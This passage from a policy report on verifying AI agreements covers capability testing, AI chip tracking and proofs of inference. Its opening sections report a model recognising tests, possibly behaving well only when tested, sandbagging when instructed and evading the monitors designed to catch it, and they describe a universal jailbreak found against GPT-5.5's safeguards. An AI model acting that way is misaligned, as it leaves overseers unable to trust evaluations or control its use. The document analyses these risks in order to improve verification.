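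These rates probably underestimate how often models recognise a test, since they count only the cases where a model says so. Astra tends to write shorter chains of thought than its predecessor and is better at controlling what they contain.

Test awareness is a direct problem when testers want to know how a model tends to behave, because the model may behave well only when it detects a test. Apollo decided that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about Astra either way. OpenAI compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on replayed tasks, and tried to allow for the problem by leaving out every task in which either model had mentioned being tested. Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious violations, compared with 53 per cent fewer in the full set. So the awareness that the models expressed doesn't explain the improvement, though unexpressed awareness might.

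A model's awareness of being tested matters for a capability test only if the model then performs worse than it could, which is known as *sandbagging*. OpenAI found that Astra could sandbag when instructed to, and could evade monitors designed to catch it. This does not show that models sandbag without being instructed to, but a verifier can no longer rule out sandbagging just because monitors did not detect it.

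Even a modest chance of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) weakens a finding of "no dangerous capability". Suppose an official thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a model has some dangerous skill, and that a test reveals the skill 90 per cent of the time if the model does not sandbag. If the test finds nothing, the chance that the model has the skill falls to about 4 per cent. If there is also a 20 per cent chance that a model with the skill would sandbag, it falls only to about 11 per cent. Repeating the test lowers the figure slightly, but never below about 8 per cent if a model that sandbags does so every time.

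### What a failed test is worth

A negative result can quickly go out of date. When Mythos Preview failed to finish the "Cooling Tower" range in April, AISI warned that this didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing parts. Results published the next month showed that the newer version had finished the range.

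One reason for caution is that a model can fail a test by chance. The formula for random inspections applies here too, with *p* as the model's true success rate. If a model fails ten times out of ten, *p* could still be as high as 26 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. A model that succeeds one time in ten has a 35 per cent chance of failing all ten attempts, but an attacker who could run it 50 times would almost certainly succeed at least once if failed attempts didn't alert the defenders.

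Test results also depend on how much effort the testers put in. Irregular saw no successful attack by Astra on a fully hardened target, meaning one with all its protections in place, and the model solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest tier. But OpenAI's own experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used, hardened browser and ran up to 64 copies of the model, without giving it any hints. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version that turned out to lack some protections, and 12 hours later it had one on the official release. The two sets of targets may not be comparable, but anyone who had read only Irregular's results could easily have underestimated the limit of Astra's ability.

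A model's failure on a test is more informative when testers have tried harder to elicit the skill. Ideally, they would keep raising the token limit until performance stopped improving. If the model is still making progress when it runs out of tokens, the failure reflects the limit more than the model's ability. Testers with access to the model's weights can also train it on similar tasks. If it still fails, it probably lacks the skill.

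Access to a model's internals might help testers tell whether it is unable to do a task or is deliberately underperforming, which is known as sandbagging. AISI has compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board's assessment of interpretability suggests that outside parties should not yet base a finding on such methods alone. A model's chain of thought is easier to read, but it may leave out important information, as with Astra.

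Testers can also look for the smaller skills that a dangerous one depends on. OpenAI did this in biology with three new tests based on unpublished laboratory results, so that Astra could not have memorised the answers. Both the ordinary model and a helpful-only version scored below the danger threshold on all three. On predicting the effects of changes to a protein, Astra scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60. These results are better evidence than a single failure on a public test. But OpenAI admits that the thresholds were difficult to set. They came from internal discussion, a survey of 14 outside experts and, for one test, a statistical baseline.

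Finally, testers have to repeat the work after release. Developers update their models, and users build better tools around them. AISI drew this lesson from the newer Mythos Preview, noting that a jump in capability doesn't always need a new model release. A negative finding that a government could use might read:

> Between 1 and 20 May 2028, we tested the version of the model with this identifying code, with its refusals removed and a budget of 100 million tokens for each attempt. It failed all 50 attempts at the attached tasks, and its performance stopped improving before the budget ran out. We found no sign of sandbagging, but our methods might miss it. We will repeat the tests within three months, or sooner if the developer changes the model.

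If a model fails all fifty attempts at a set of tasks, the results suggest that its true success rate on those tasks, under the same conditions, is below about 6 per cent. This finding is much narrower than "this model cannot carry out a cyberattack", but others could check it.

### GPT-5.5's untested safeguards

A developer can acknowledge that its model has a dangerous skill but claim that users can't access it. OpenAI took this position when it released GPT-5.5 to the public in April 2026. AISI had found the model to be among the strongest it had tested on cyber tasks. OpenAI relied on refusals and filters to stop everyone except vetted users from using the model's cyber skills.

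AISI tested the safeguards before release. Within six hours, its experts found a "universal jailbreak", a method of getting round the safeguards that works across many forbidden requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, and that outside specialists it had brought in had tested the final version and confirmed that it blocked every serious cyber jailbreak they had verified. But AISI could not run the tests it needed to verify that version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

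The last independent test found a serious flaw in the safeguards, and only the company could vouch for the fix, though the safeguards may well have worked. The experts needed just six hours to find the flaw, which is a reason to doubt that it was the only one. Transformer argues that no developer should decide whether such a model is safe to release. A more modest remedy would be to make the final test part of the release timetable, so that a late fix automatically gives the testers more time. They would also need proof that the version they tested is the one the company runs, which partly requires checking the hardware.

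### Who should run the tests

Companies have some advantages in testing their own models. They have the weights, the training data and the unreleased versions, and they can start testing months before outsiders see anything. Apollo, an outside tester, had three days. Companies also have far more computing power. OpenAI reports that one part of its automated search for jailbreaks in Astra used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on a single A100, an older AI chip, not counting the computing power used by the models carrying out the attacks. The browser result suggests that a well-equipped company may find abilities that outsiders miss.

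The main argument against relying on companies to test their own models is that they profit from releasing them. A company that wants to launch on a certain date has an incentive to stop testing once the results are acceptable, even if nobody is dishonest. Outside testers can also give rival companies' models the same tasks under the same limits, as AISI does, whereas each company tends to choose its own tests and thresholds. Foreign governments, moreover, are unlikely to accept a developer's word.

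An evaluator's independence is a matter of degree. A private evaluator depends on the developer for access to the next model, and so does a government institute if the developer's cooperation is voluntary. Either may therefore hesitate to publish harsh findings.

A company's report that its own model is dangerous also deserves checking, because it implies that the model is powerful, which may attract customers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made this point about a competitor when he described talk of the risks of Mythos as "fear-based marketing". Such a report can seem trustworthy because it appears to go against the company's interests. OpenAI's announcement that Astra had reached the Critical level, for example, brought the company extra costs and restrictions. A false claim of danger is also less likely than a false claim of safety to lead to an unsafe release.

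It is probably best for companies to do most of the searching for what a model can do and for outsiders to check their conclusions. The company would hand over its full test records, including the failures and the token budgets. Independent testers would repeat a sample of the work, add secret tasks, and attack the final safeguards before release. They would need several weeks, the model's chain of thought, and the helpful-only version, which is not trained to refuse harmful requests. They should spend most of that time on the company's claims that the model can't do something, since a single demonstration can confirm an ability.

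## Finding and counting AI chips

To check how a state has used its AI chips, inspectors need to know how many it has and where they are. Each chip is recorded at the factory, tracked through every sale and registered to a named site. Inspectors visit the site and count the chips there. They then search for unregistered sites, which is by far the hardest step.

No international body finds and counts AI chips yet. Most of the practical experience comes from the United States, which has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022 and has struggled to find out where the chips go.

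### How big a hidden run would be

The draft declaration set its limit at 10²⁶ operations for one model. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so training a model at that limit would take 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or roughly 32,000 chips for 90 days. Each H100 draws up to 700 watts, or about 1.4 kilowatts with its share of the server, network and cooling, so a site with that many chips would need about 45 megawatts.

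Newer chips make the site smaller. Nvidia's Blackwell generation followed the H100 family, and the company now sells an even faster generation, Vera Rubin. If we assume, in round numbers, that a Blackwell chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second and needs 2 kilowatts in all, the same run takes about 13,000 chips and 26 megawatts. Training with less precise numbers can roughly double the speed, which would reduce the number of chips needed to about 6,500.

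These are tiny shares of the world's stock. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites the research group Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips. A register that covered 99 per cent of them would miss about 200,000, enough for six hidden runs at once if each chip were as fast as an H100.

### From the factory to the buyer

The best place to start a register is the factory, because few companies can make these chips. TSMC fabricates almost all of them and dominates the packaging step that joins processors to memory. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart count fewer than 20 plants that fabricate the newest chips.

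Inspectors at those plants could log every chip before it left. They could also compare the total with sales of high-bandwidth memory, since under-reporting output would leave some of that memory unaccounted for. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip is logged, the search for hidden sites only has to cover chips that existed when the agreement began. Those chips will wear out, but better training methods may meanwhile reduce the number needed to cheat.

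The existing stock of AI chips is poorly documented. Epoch traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China and nearly 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Knowing who owns the chips doesn't tell inspectors where they are. Epoch's catalogue of data centres, which covers only large sites visible in public sources, accounts for 15 per cent of the chips. A government with legal powers could certainly do better, but if it started from public data, it would still have to locate most of them.

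Resale explains part of the gap. Some buyers purchase directly from Nvidia, while others buy from server builders or through a few big distributors, which sell to small resellers around the world. Under US law, Nvidia isn't responsible for what a reseller does with the chips unless Nvidia has "knowledge" of a planned diversion, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026). Sellers aren't allowed to ignore warning signs, but the documentation gets sparser with each sale, and anyone in the chain can forge it. Avellar and Grunewald rate checks on export documents as the least effective way of locating chips.

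Smuggling explains another part, and nobody has measured it well. Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* cites an estimate that smugglers took about 140,000 advanced chips into China in 2024, equal to 10 per cent of the country's training capacity. Higher estimates put the share at 40 per cent. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) says Reuters linked an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, to at least $7.5 billion in shipments of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms. That figure is unconfirmed. Megaspeed says it complies with export law, and the Justice Department is investigating.

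Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee in December 2026 that smugglers had got computers containing its chips into China. He said the diversion happened "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Two months earlier, the company had called the known diversion insignificant. That may be true as a share of the market, since 140,000 chips are less than 1 per cent of the world's stock. But the number matters more to a verifier, because 140,000 H100s could carry out four of the runs described above at the same time.

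China also makes its own AI chips, in factories where no foreign inspector keeps records. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports an allegation that Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from Taiwan's TSMC through front companies. If that is true, a narrow supply chain isn't enough to track chips, and factories must also find out who their customers are.

### Counting at the site

A register of chips in use would require each operator to list its chips and their locations, and to name the new owner if it sells any. Scher and Thiergart think a regulator could set one up within a year. The United States already does this on a small scale. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, requires foreign data centres in its approval scheme to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. For other buyers, BIS has records of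 what exporters shipped but no list of what is now at each site.

Before an inspection, the operator hands over a list of serial numbers and a plan of the racks. Inspectors pick machines at random and compare the numbers on them with the list. A sampling formula gives the number of machines to check, but it works only if inspectors can recognise a fake.

In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men connected with Super Micro, an American server builder, with conspiring to smuggle servers to China. According to the indictment, as Avellar and Grunewald describe it, the conspirators replaced the servers with non-working replicas carrying copied labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. An inspector who read only the stickers could have checked every machine without detecting the replicas.

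Avellar and Grunewald recommend confirming that the equipment works, looking for signs of tampering and checking everyone's credentials. Inspectors might also give a machine a calculation that only a real AI chip could finish in time. Another option is to name a particular chip and require its owner to send it back at short notice, which is very difficult if the chip is in another country. Video tours cost much less than visits, but the operator can stage them or, increasingly, fake the video with AI.

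These checks miss any chips in rooms that inspectors never enter. Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing the IAEA's practice of comparing a building with its design documents, to make sure there is no space for an undeclared cluster.

### What satellites and power data reveal

A large AI data centre is hard to hide because almost all the electricity it uses turns into heat. The equipment that removes this heat is the main feature that distinguishes the site from other buildings in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts, which they equate with about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Analysts can also use infrared images, building permits and power grid records.

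Both sites in the worked example are above that line. A patient or well-organised cheat could get below it:

| Plan for a run of 10²⁶ operations | Chips at each site | Power at each site |
|---|---|---|
| H100, one site, 90 days | 32,000 | 45 MW |
| Blackwell, one site, 90 days | 13,000 | 26 MW |
| Blackwell, one site, one year | 3,200 | 6 MW |
| Blackwell, ten sites, 90 days | 1,300 | 2.6 MW |

The last plan would need somewhat more chips than the table shows, because distant sites lose time exchanging data. It would also need more staff, which means more potential whistleblowers. But a building that uses 2.6 megawatts looks much like many factories and warehouses, and there are far more buildings of that size to examine.

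Scher and Thiergart are less optimistic than Koopmanschap and Barten about satellites. They think a search for secret data centres might work if the agreement covered only sites with more than 50,000 chips, and they would rely mainly on tracking the chips themselves. The disagreement is probably smaller than it looks, because the 10-megawatt figure only concerns whether a satellite can pick out a data centre. Most of the world's tens of thousands of data centres have no AI chips, and a picture of the roof doesn't show what is in the racks. A state could also put the chips next to a smelter that uses far more power, or generate its own electricity so that the chips' power use doesn't appear in grid records.

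### Measuring distance by reply time

A chip can also help to show where it is. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that its maker built in and sends it back. Signals can't travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. The signal has to go both ways, so if the reply takes *t* milliseconds, the chip is at most

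150 × *t* kilometres

from the server. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed, but a careful verifier uses the higher figure in case a cheat has a faster radio link.

Suppose a chip should be in southern Malaysia, and a landmark server in nearby Singapore measures how long the chip takes to reply. If the reply takes 8 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,200 kilometres of the server. A reply from the Chinese island of Hainan, about 1,900 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least about 12.7 milliseconds, so the chip passes the check. If the reply takes 20 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 3,000 kilometres away, so it may be in China or in Malaysia on a slow connection.

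Timing a chip's replies to a server can prove that the chip is nearby but not that it is far away, because a cheat can delay a reply but can't speed it up. A rule should therefore require each chip to show that it is close to an approved landmark, rather than look only for chips that seem to be in China.

How precisely a chip can be located depends mostly on how close the nearest server is. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) predicts that most measurements will identify only the country, but that a server very close to the chip could locate it much more exactly. Each millisecond that the chip spends on the signature adds 150 kilometres to the calculated maximum distance from the server. That distance is the radius of a circle around the server, and with several servers, the chip must be in the area where all the circles overlap.

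*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a trial on rented cloud processors that used this overlap to reject false locations. One of the 169 measuring stations that responded reported a reply in under a millisecond, which was too fast to be possible from the location its operator had mistakenly registered. The method discarded that station because its result was inconsistent with the others, but the error shows that somebody also has to check the stations' registered locations.

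The signature stops a computer in Malaysia from responding in place of a chip in China, as long as the key stays secret. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by small physical quirks instead of a key. Their prototype recognised chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy, though only in small tests.

The method also works only when the chip is switched on and connected. It can't track a chip that is switched off in a port or warehouse, and a smuggler can keep a chip offline. A long period without contact is a reason to send an inspector, provided the chip is listed in the register.

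### Inspectors now or secure chips later

Scher and Thiergart compare a low-technology approach, based on visits and a register, with a high-technology one in which chips report their own location. They assume the cheater is a major state willing to spend billions of dollars, a much harder case than a smuggling ring.

The low-technology approach could start almost at once. States would declare their sites, inspectors would check a random sample of the chips, and cameras and guarded perimeters would stop anyone from moving chips between visits. But this approach is intrusive. Foreign inspectors would walk through some of the most valuable buildings in the country, and cameras would stay after they left. Even an honest count would reveal to a rival how much computing power the state has. Scher and Thiergart suggest moving chips into fewer, larger sites. That would make inspection cheaper, but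 an enemy could then destroy the chips by hitting fewer targets.

With the high-technology approach, nobody has to enter the data centre, and a chip might reveal only its general location. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that the keys in existing chips would survive an attack by a capable state. They expect better-protected chips to take at least two years to develop, and more than another year to replace much of the existing stock. A faster alternative is to fit existing chips with a small secure processor inside a case that destroys the chip if someone opens it. They estimate that this would take one or two years to develop and a year to produce and fit. Technicians would have to find each chip and get access to it once.

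The high-technology approach moves some of the intrusion from the data centre to the factory, because each side would want to check the other's chip designs for hidden flaws and watch the plants that make the chips. A state that makes its own chips might find this harder to accept than inspections of its data centres. The two approaches work best together, with inspectors covering the years before secure chips are common and then going mainly where the chips' reports look wrong.

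### American export control in practice

BIS can carry out end-use checks, in which it visits foreign buyers to see whether goods are where the licence requires them to be. It can also review the documents behind a shipment, although Avellar and Grunewald could not establish how systematically it does this. They describe BIS as having a small budget and outdated technology. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS for the 2027 fiscal year, which would have to cover all controlled exports, not only AI chips. Avellar and Grunewald think even that would not be enough, so they want exporters and independent auditors to do more of the checking. No system for accrediting such auditors exists yet.

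Much of the work therefore falls to the companies. Huang told senators that Nvidia's general counsel stopped sales to Megaspeed after Nvidia couldn't complete some inspections of shipments. He also said the company had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. A company can refuse to sell more chips to a customer, but it can't force the customer to allow an inspection.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that shows which chips a customer has and where they are. The Commerce Department can audit the results. The tool relies on a digital certificate that Nvidia puts in each chip at the factory and on signed data that include network delays, according to the Vietnamese site CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026). CBS News' *Nvidia expands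 chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported that the tool already covered more than 100,000 processors. That is about 0.5 per cent of Epoch's world total.

Congress is close to making some form of tracking compulsory. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for exported advanced chips. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to include the act in the annual defence bill, which both chambers still had to pass.

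The Act may change less than its name suggests. The version a House committee approved 42–0 in March did not require companies to build tracking technology into chips. It accepted some existing business practices as security mechanisms and let the commerce secretary waive parts of the rules, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). If the Commerce Department accepts company declarations as sufficient, the law will add little to the existing paperwork, which smugglers already know how to forge.

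A separate bill, which the Senate passed in May, would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines that result from their information.

### Objections from chip makers and from China

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Act's requirements new, unproven and possibly unworkable. Bill Foster, a congressman and physicist who co-sponsored the Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could comply. They never put it in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Nvidia's decision to impose Fleet Intelligence on customers is better evidence that it could comply. Cost is not much of an obstacle either. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million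 to set up and run for several years.

Another objection, a more technical one, is that cheats could fool the software. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* argues that a smuggler supplying a large data centre would have to fake the locations of thousands of chips. This is a good answer for smuggling, where extra cost and risk deter people, but a much weaker one for a treaty, because a state that had learned to extract the key from one chip could pay to extract thousands.

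Critics also worry about security. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location features would give attackers a new way in. *The Chip Security Act*, from the CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, responds that the text doesn't require a "kill switch" or anything else that hinders a chip's functions. That addresses deliberate shutdown, but the location features could still contain an ordinary software flaw. Operators who keep their most sensitive machines off the internet would also have to connect them or accept inspections.

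The industry group ITI fears that foreign customers will stop trusting American chips. In its Dataquest article, *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, ITI objects especially to language about "workload verification methods", which could mean reporting what customers run. Location checks don't need that information, so Congress could meet this objection by leaving those methods out of the act.

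China's government objects to tracking AI chips. In the summer of 2025, its cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over "serious security issues" with the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator cited claims by American experts that Nvidia's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). Nvidia denies building in back doors. But according to I-Connect007, American officials have secretly put physical trackers in some shipments of AI servers, so Chinese suspicion of American hardware has some basis.

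China is unlikely to accept a treaty that relies on a tracking system the United States designed to keep chips out of China. Some of the technology could still serve both sides if each helped to design it and ran some of the landmark servers. A chip could deliberately delay its replies so that they proved only that it was in the right region. China would also have to declare its smuggled chips, which it is unlikely to do if the United States could use the list to prosecute the suppliers. An agreement would probably need an amnesty covering smuggled chips already in China. American prosecutors would dislike this, but it would give inspectors a much more accurate first count.

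## Checking what AI chips are used for

Inspectors who have counted the chips at a site still don't know what the chips are being used for. The owner of the 10,000-chip site in the earlier example might declare that 16 million of its 21.6 million chip-hours were used for inference, and inspectors would have to confirm that. They could copy and read everything on the machines, but few companies or states would agree to this because it would give inspectors the model weights, the training data and the customers' messages.

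There are four main ways to check a *workload*, the job a set of chips is doing, while exposing much less. The chips can sign a statement of what software they are running. Separate devices can record the traffic between chips. Inspectors can repeat a random sample of the declared work on machines they trust. The owner can supply a mathematical proof that it did the work as declared.

### Signed statements from the chip

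*Attestation* relies on a *hash*, a short fingerprint calculated from a file. Changing a single character in the file changes the hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. When a machine starts up, a protected part of the chip calculates the hash of the software the machine loads. The inspector sends a random number, as in a location check, and the chip signs both the number and the hash with its built-in key. The inspector then checks the signature against the maker's records and looks for the hash in a list of approved programs. Because the number is new each time, the owner can't reuse an old signed reply.

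The inspector does not need to see the data. With confidential computing, which the UN Scientific Advisory Board suggested for testing private models, the chip also hides the data from the machine's owner. *AViD Workshop 2026*, from the AI safety research group FAR.AI, reports that modern processors and some AI chips already have these features. Companies have their own reasons to improve the technology. For example, Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* announces joint research on protecting the company's model weights and its users' data.

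Attestation is the most mature of the four methods as a product, but it is poorly suited to checks between rival states. The inspector has to trust the firm that designed the chip, the factory that made it and everyone who has handled the secret keys. Baker and colleagues rate untrusted suppliers as a severe security problem and warn that insecure chips may need replacing.

An inspector may learn too little even from a genuine statement. If the hash belongs to an ordinary program for training models, the owner could be using that program to train a permitted model or a forbidden one. According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors still need a way to establish which code, model and data a machine is using when its owner is trying to disguise them.

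### Recording the traffic between chips

In a large training run, each chip handles only part of the work, so thousands of chips constantly exchange results. Inspectors can record these exchanges with a *network tap*, a device that copies the data passing between machines. Both sides would first examine the tap's design and watch technicians install it. The tap would encrypt and store the traffic, and the owner would declare what work the chips had done. A "trusted cluster", a small group of computers that both sides had helped to secure, would then compare the recording with the declaration and report only whether the two agreed.

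The pattern of traffic between chips gives some evidence of whether they are being used for training or inference. Chips in a training run usually exchange results in step with one another, whereas chips doing inference tend to work in smaller groups on separate requests. This evidence won't settle a dispute between governments, so the cluster also has to examine the traffic's contents.

With a tap, the inspector no longer has to trust the chip's maker, but both sides have to trust the tap and the cluster. Baker and colleagues think taps could be added to existing chips, although the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware around the chip. The method is much less mature than attestation. Engineers still have to design or find suitable taps, and nobody has shown how to confirm from recorded traffic that a cluster did the declared work and nothing else. A tap records only what passes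 through it, so it is better at exposing a job spread over thousands of chips than a small job inside one machine.

### Repeating a sample of the work

To prepare for *recomputation*, a developer saves a copy of the model's weights, called a checkpoint, at regular intervals during training. The developer gives inspectors the hash of each checkpoint and of the data used in between, so it can't change them later without being detected. After the run, the inspectors choose some intervals at random. For each one, a trusted cluster loads the checkpoint from the start of the interval, repeats the training on the declared data and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

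Suppose a 90-day run is divided into 10,000 intervals of about 13 minutes each. If 5 per cent of them are falsely reported, checking 59 at random gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. Those 59 intervals are only 0.6 per cent of the run, but a trusted cluster with a hundredth as many chips as the developer would need 53 days to repeat them. To detect false reports in time, the parties will have to build a fairly large trusted cluster or spread the checks over the whole run.

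Recomputation shows that the declared work is genuine. To check for undeclared work, Baker and colleagues would add sensors, such as power meters, that estimate how much computing the whole site did. Inspectors would compare this total with the declared work. The comparison is difficult because power use depends on the job and on how efficiently the software runs it, and nobody can yet predict either well enough.

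The inspector has to trust the sensors and the cluster, but not the chips under inspection. The owner has to trust the cluster even more, since it will hold the weights and training data, if only briefly. The basic technique is old and simple, but its use for verification is still at the research stage. One open problem is how to recognise code and data designed to pass a partial check.

### Why the same job can give different answers

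Recomputation is difficult because repeating an AI calculation often gives a different result, even when everybody is honest. Most models use *floating-point* arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds after each step, so the order of the steps can change the result.

Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves the total at 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

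A chip splits a long sum into pieces and combines them in whatever order is fastest. That order can depend on the type of chip, the software and how many requests the chip is handling at once. The resulting differences in the total are usually tiny. But a language model writes by scoring possible next tokens, and when two have almost the same score, a tiny difference can change which one it picks. Solberg (2026) points out in *Sable* that a single changed choice affects every token after it. An honest provider and an honest inspector could therefore get quite different replies to the same prompt.

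One way to prevent rounding differences is to fix the order of every operation, which slows the computation somewhat. Another is to convert the model to whole-number arithmetic, which avoids these differences but slightly changes how the model behaves.

Inspectors can also allow for small differences by feeding the recorded reply to the model and comparing its internal values at each step with those the provider reported. Because the model doesn't write the reply again, a near-tie between two possible tokens can't change the rest of the text. *TOPLOC*, a method for customers of AI services, stores a summary of these values in 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. In the paper's own tests, it detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision without a false alarm, even across different types of chip. Checking is also much faster than generating the reply, because the model can process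 a finished reply all at once.

These results are excellent, but they come from the paper's own experiments. A state that knew how much difference the inspectors would accept could try to keep its cheating within that limit. A tighter limit leaves less room for cheating but causes more false alarms against honest operators. The parties would have to agree on the limit, as they would on any other error rate.

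### How a proof can be quicker than the calculation

It may seem impossible to check a long calculation without repeating it. A small example shows how it can work.

Much of a model's arithmetic consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose a developer claims that table A times table B gives table C, and each has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns. Doing the multiplication again in the ordinary way takes a trillion steps. The inspector can instead choose a column of random numbers, *r*, and check whether

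A × (B × *r*) = C × *r*

This takes about 300 million steps. The developer had to fix C before learning *r*, so if C is wrong anywhere, the two sides will almost certainly differ. Solberg uses a number system with about 2 billion values, so the chance that a wrong C passes is at most about one in 2 billion.

A *zero-knowledge proof* applies related ideas to the whole calculation. The developer first publishes a *commitment* to the weights. Nobody can read the weights from it, and the developer can't swap them for others later. For each reply, the developer also commits to the intermediate results. It then calculates the random challenges from a hash of those commitments, so no inspector has to be present to choose them. It masks the values it reveals with extra random numbers. Anyone with the commitment, the prompt and the reply can check the proof without seeing the weights.

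The inspector has to trust the mathematics and the checking software, but not the chip, its maker or the developer. Proofs have always been slow to produce, however. An early version of *TOPLOC* (2025) estimated that a method of the time would take about 23 days to prove a single 2,000-token reply. Jois, Kayman and Ozdemir (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, put existing systems at hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters (the numbers in the weights). They propose checking samples of the calculation instead of proving all of it, which is faster but less certain.

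### FlashProve

In early November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a free prototype built with collaborators at the universities EPFL and MIT and the company StarkWare. The team tested it on a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* reports that each proof takes up about 19 megabytes. Checking one takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor with 24 threads (tasks run in parallel), or 21 seconds with one. Making the proofs takes about 72 times as much chip time as processing the same text normally, and about 94 times at the heaviest load the team tested.

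An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). FlashProve proves about 110 tokens a second, so it would take nine seconds.

No provider would pay 72 times the normal cost for every reply, but it doesn't have to. Suppose it proves a random 0.1 per cent of replies. That adds 72 × 0.1 per cent, or about 7 per cent, to its GPU time (GPUs are the chips that run the model). If it secretly used a cheaper model for 10,000 replies, the chance that the sample would include at least one of them is

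1 − 0.999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.995 per cent

The chance of detection depends on the number of substituted replies, not the total number of replies, because each reply has the same one-in-1,000 chance of selection. With 500 substituted replies the chance of detection is 39 per cent, and with one it is 0.1 per cent. Sampling would catch a provider that routinely swapped models, but would probably miss one that did so for a few important customers.

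The example assumes that the provider can't predict which replies the inspector will choose, so the provider should commit to all its replies before the inspector draws the sample. The 7 per cent may be too high for a real service, because the comparison was with a server that only reads text, and writing text generally takes more chip time per token than reading it does.

A more serious difficulty is that FlashProve proves the output of a whole-number version of the model, while commercial services use floating-point arithmetic. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the whole-number model's first choice at every position. According to Solberg, the two versions disagreed about the next token 6.8 per cent of the time on one set of texts. At that rate, if the disagreements were independent, a 100-token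 reply would match throughout less than once in 1,000 times. A provider would have to switch its service to the whole-number version or use a looser check, which gives less assurance.

By default, each proof covers one token in a 1,024-token window, which is far shorter than many real conversations. An optional setting checks the whole reply against the looser standard, with no measurable loss of speed. Solberg adds that FlashProve doesn't check the random choices most services make among likely tokens, and that it would accept a reply someone had cut short as complete. His company, MoonMath.ai, has a rival system, so he has an interest in finding such gaps, but Anthropic acknowledges several of them in its own report.

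The team used Lean, a formal proof language, to prove that the protocol is secure and to write a slow reference checker. The fast checker, which people would use in practice, has no such guarantee, though the two checkers agreed on every test proof. Help Net Security notes that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match.

FlashProve could still let outside evaluators confirm that the model they tested is the one a company offers to the public, which they usually have to take on trust today. But a proof only identifies the model that produced a reply, and doesn't show that the reply is true or the model is safe. Providers also make proofs after the model replies, so a tampered reply may reach the user before anyone detects it, according to Exame's *Anthropic cria sistema para verificar qual IA gerou uma resposta* (2026).

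### Rival proof systems

Solberg's system, Sable, covers a whole reply, including the random choices and where the model stops. Unlike FlashProve, it doesn't hide the weights. About 19,000 proofs would reveal them, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | 400 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
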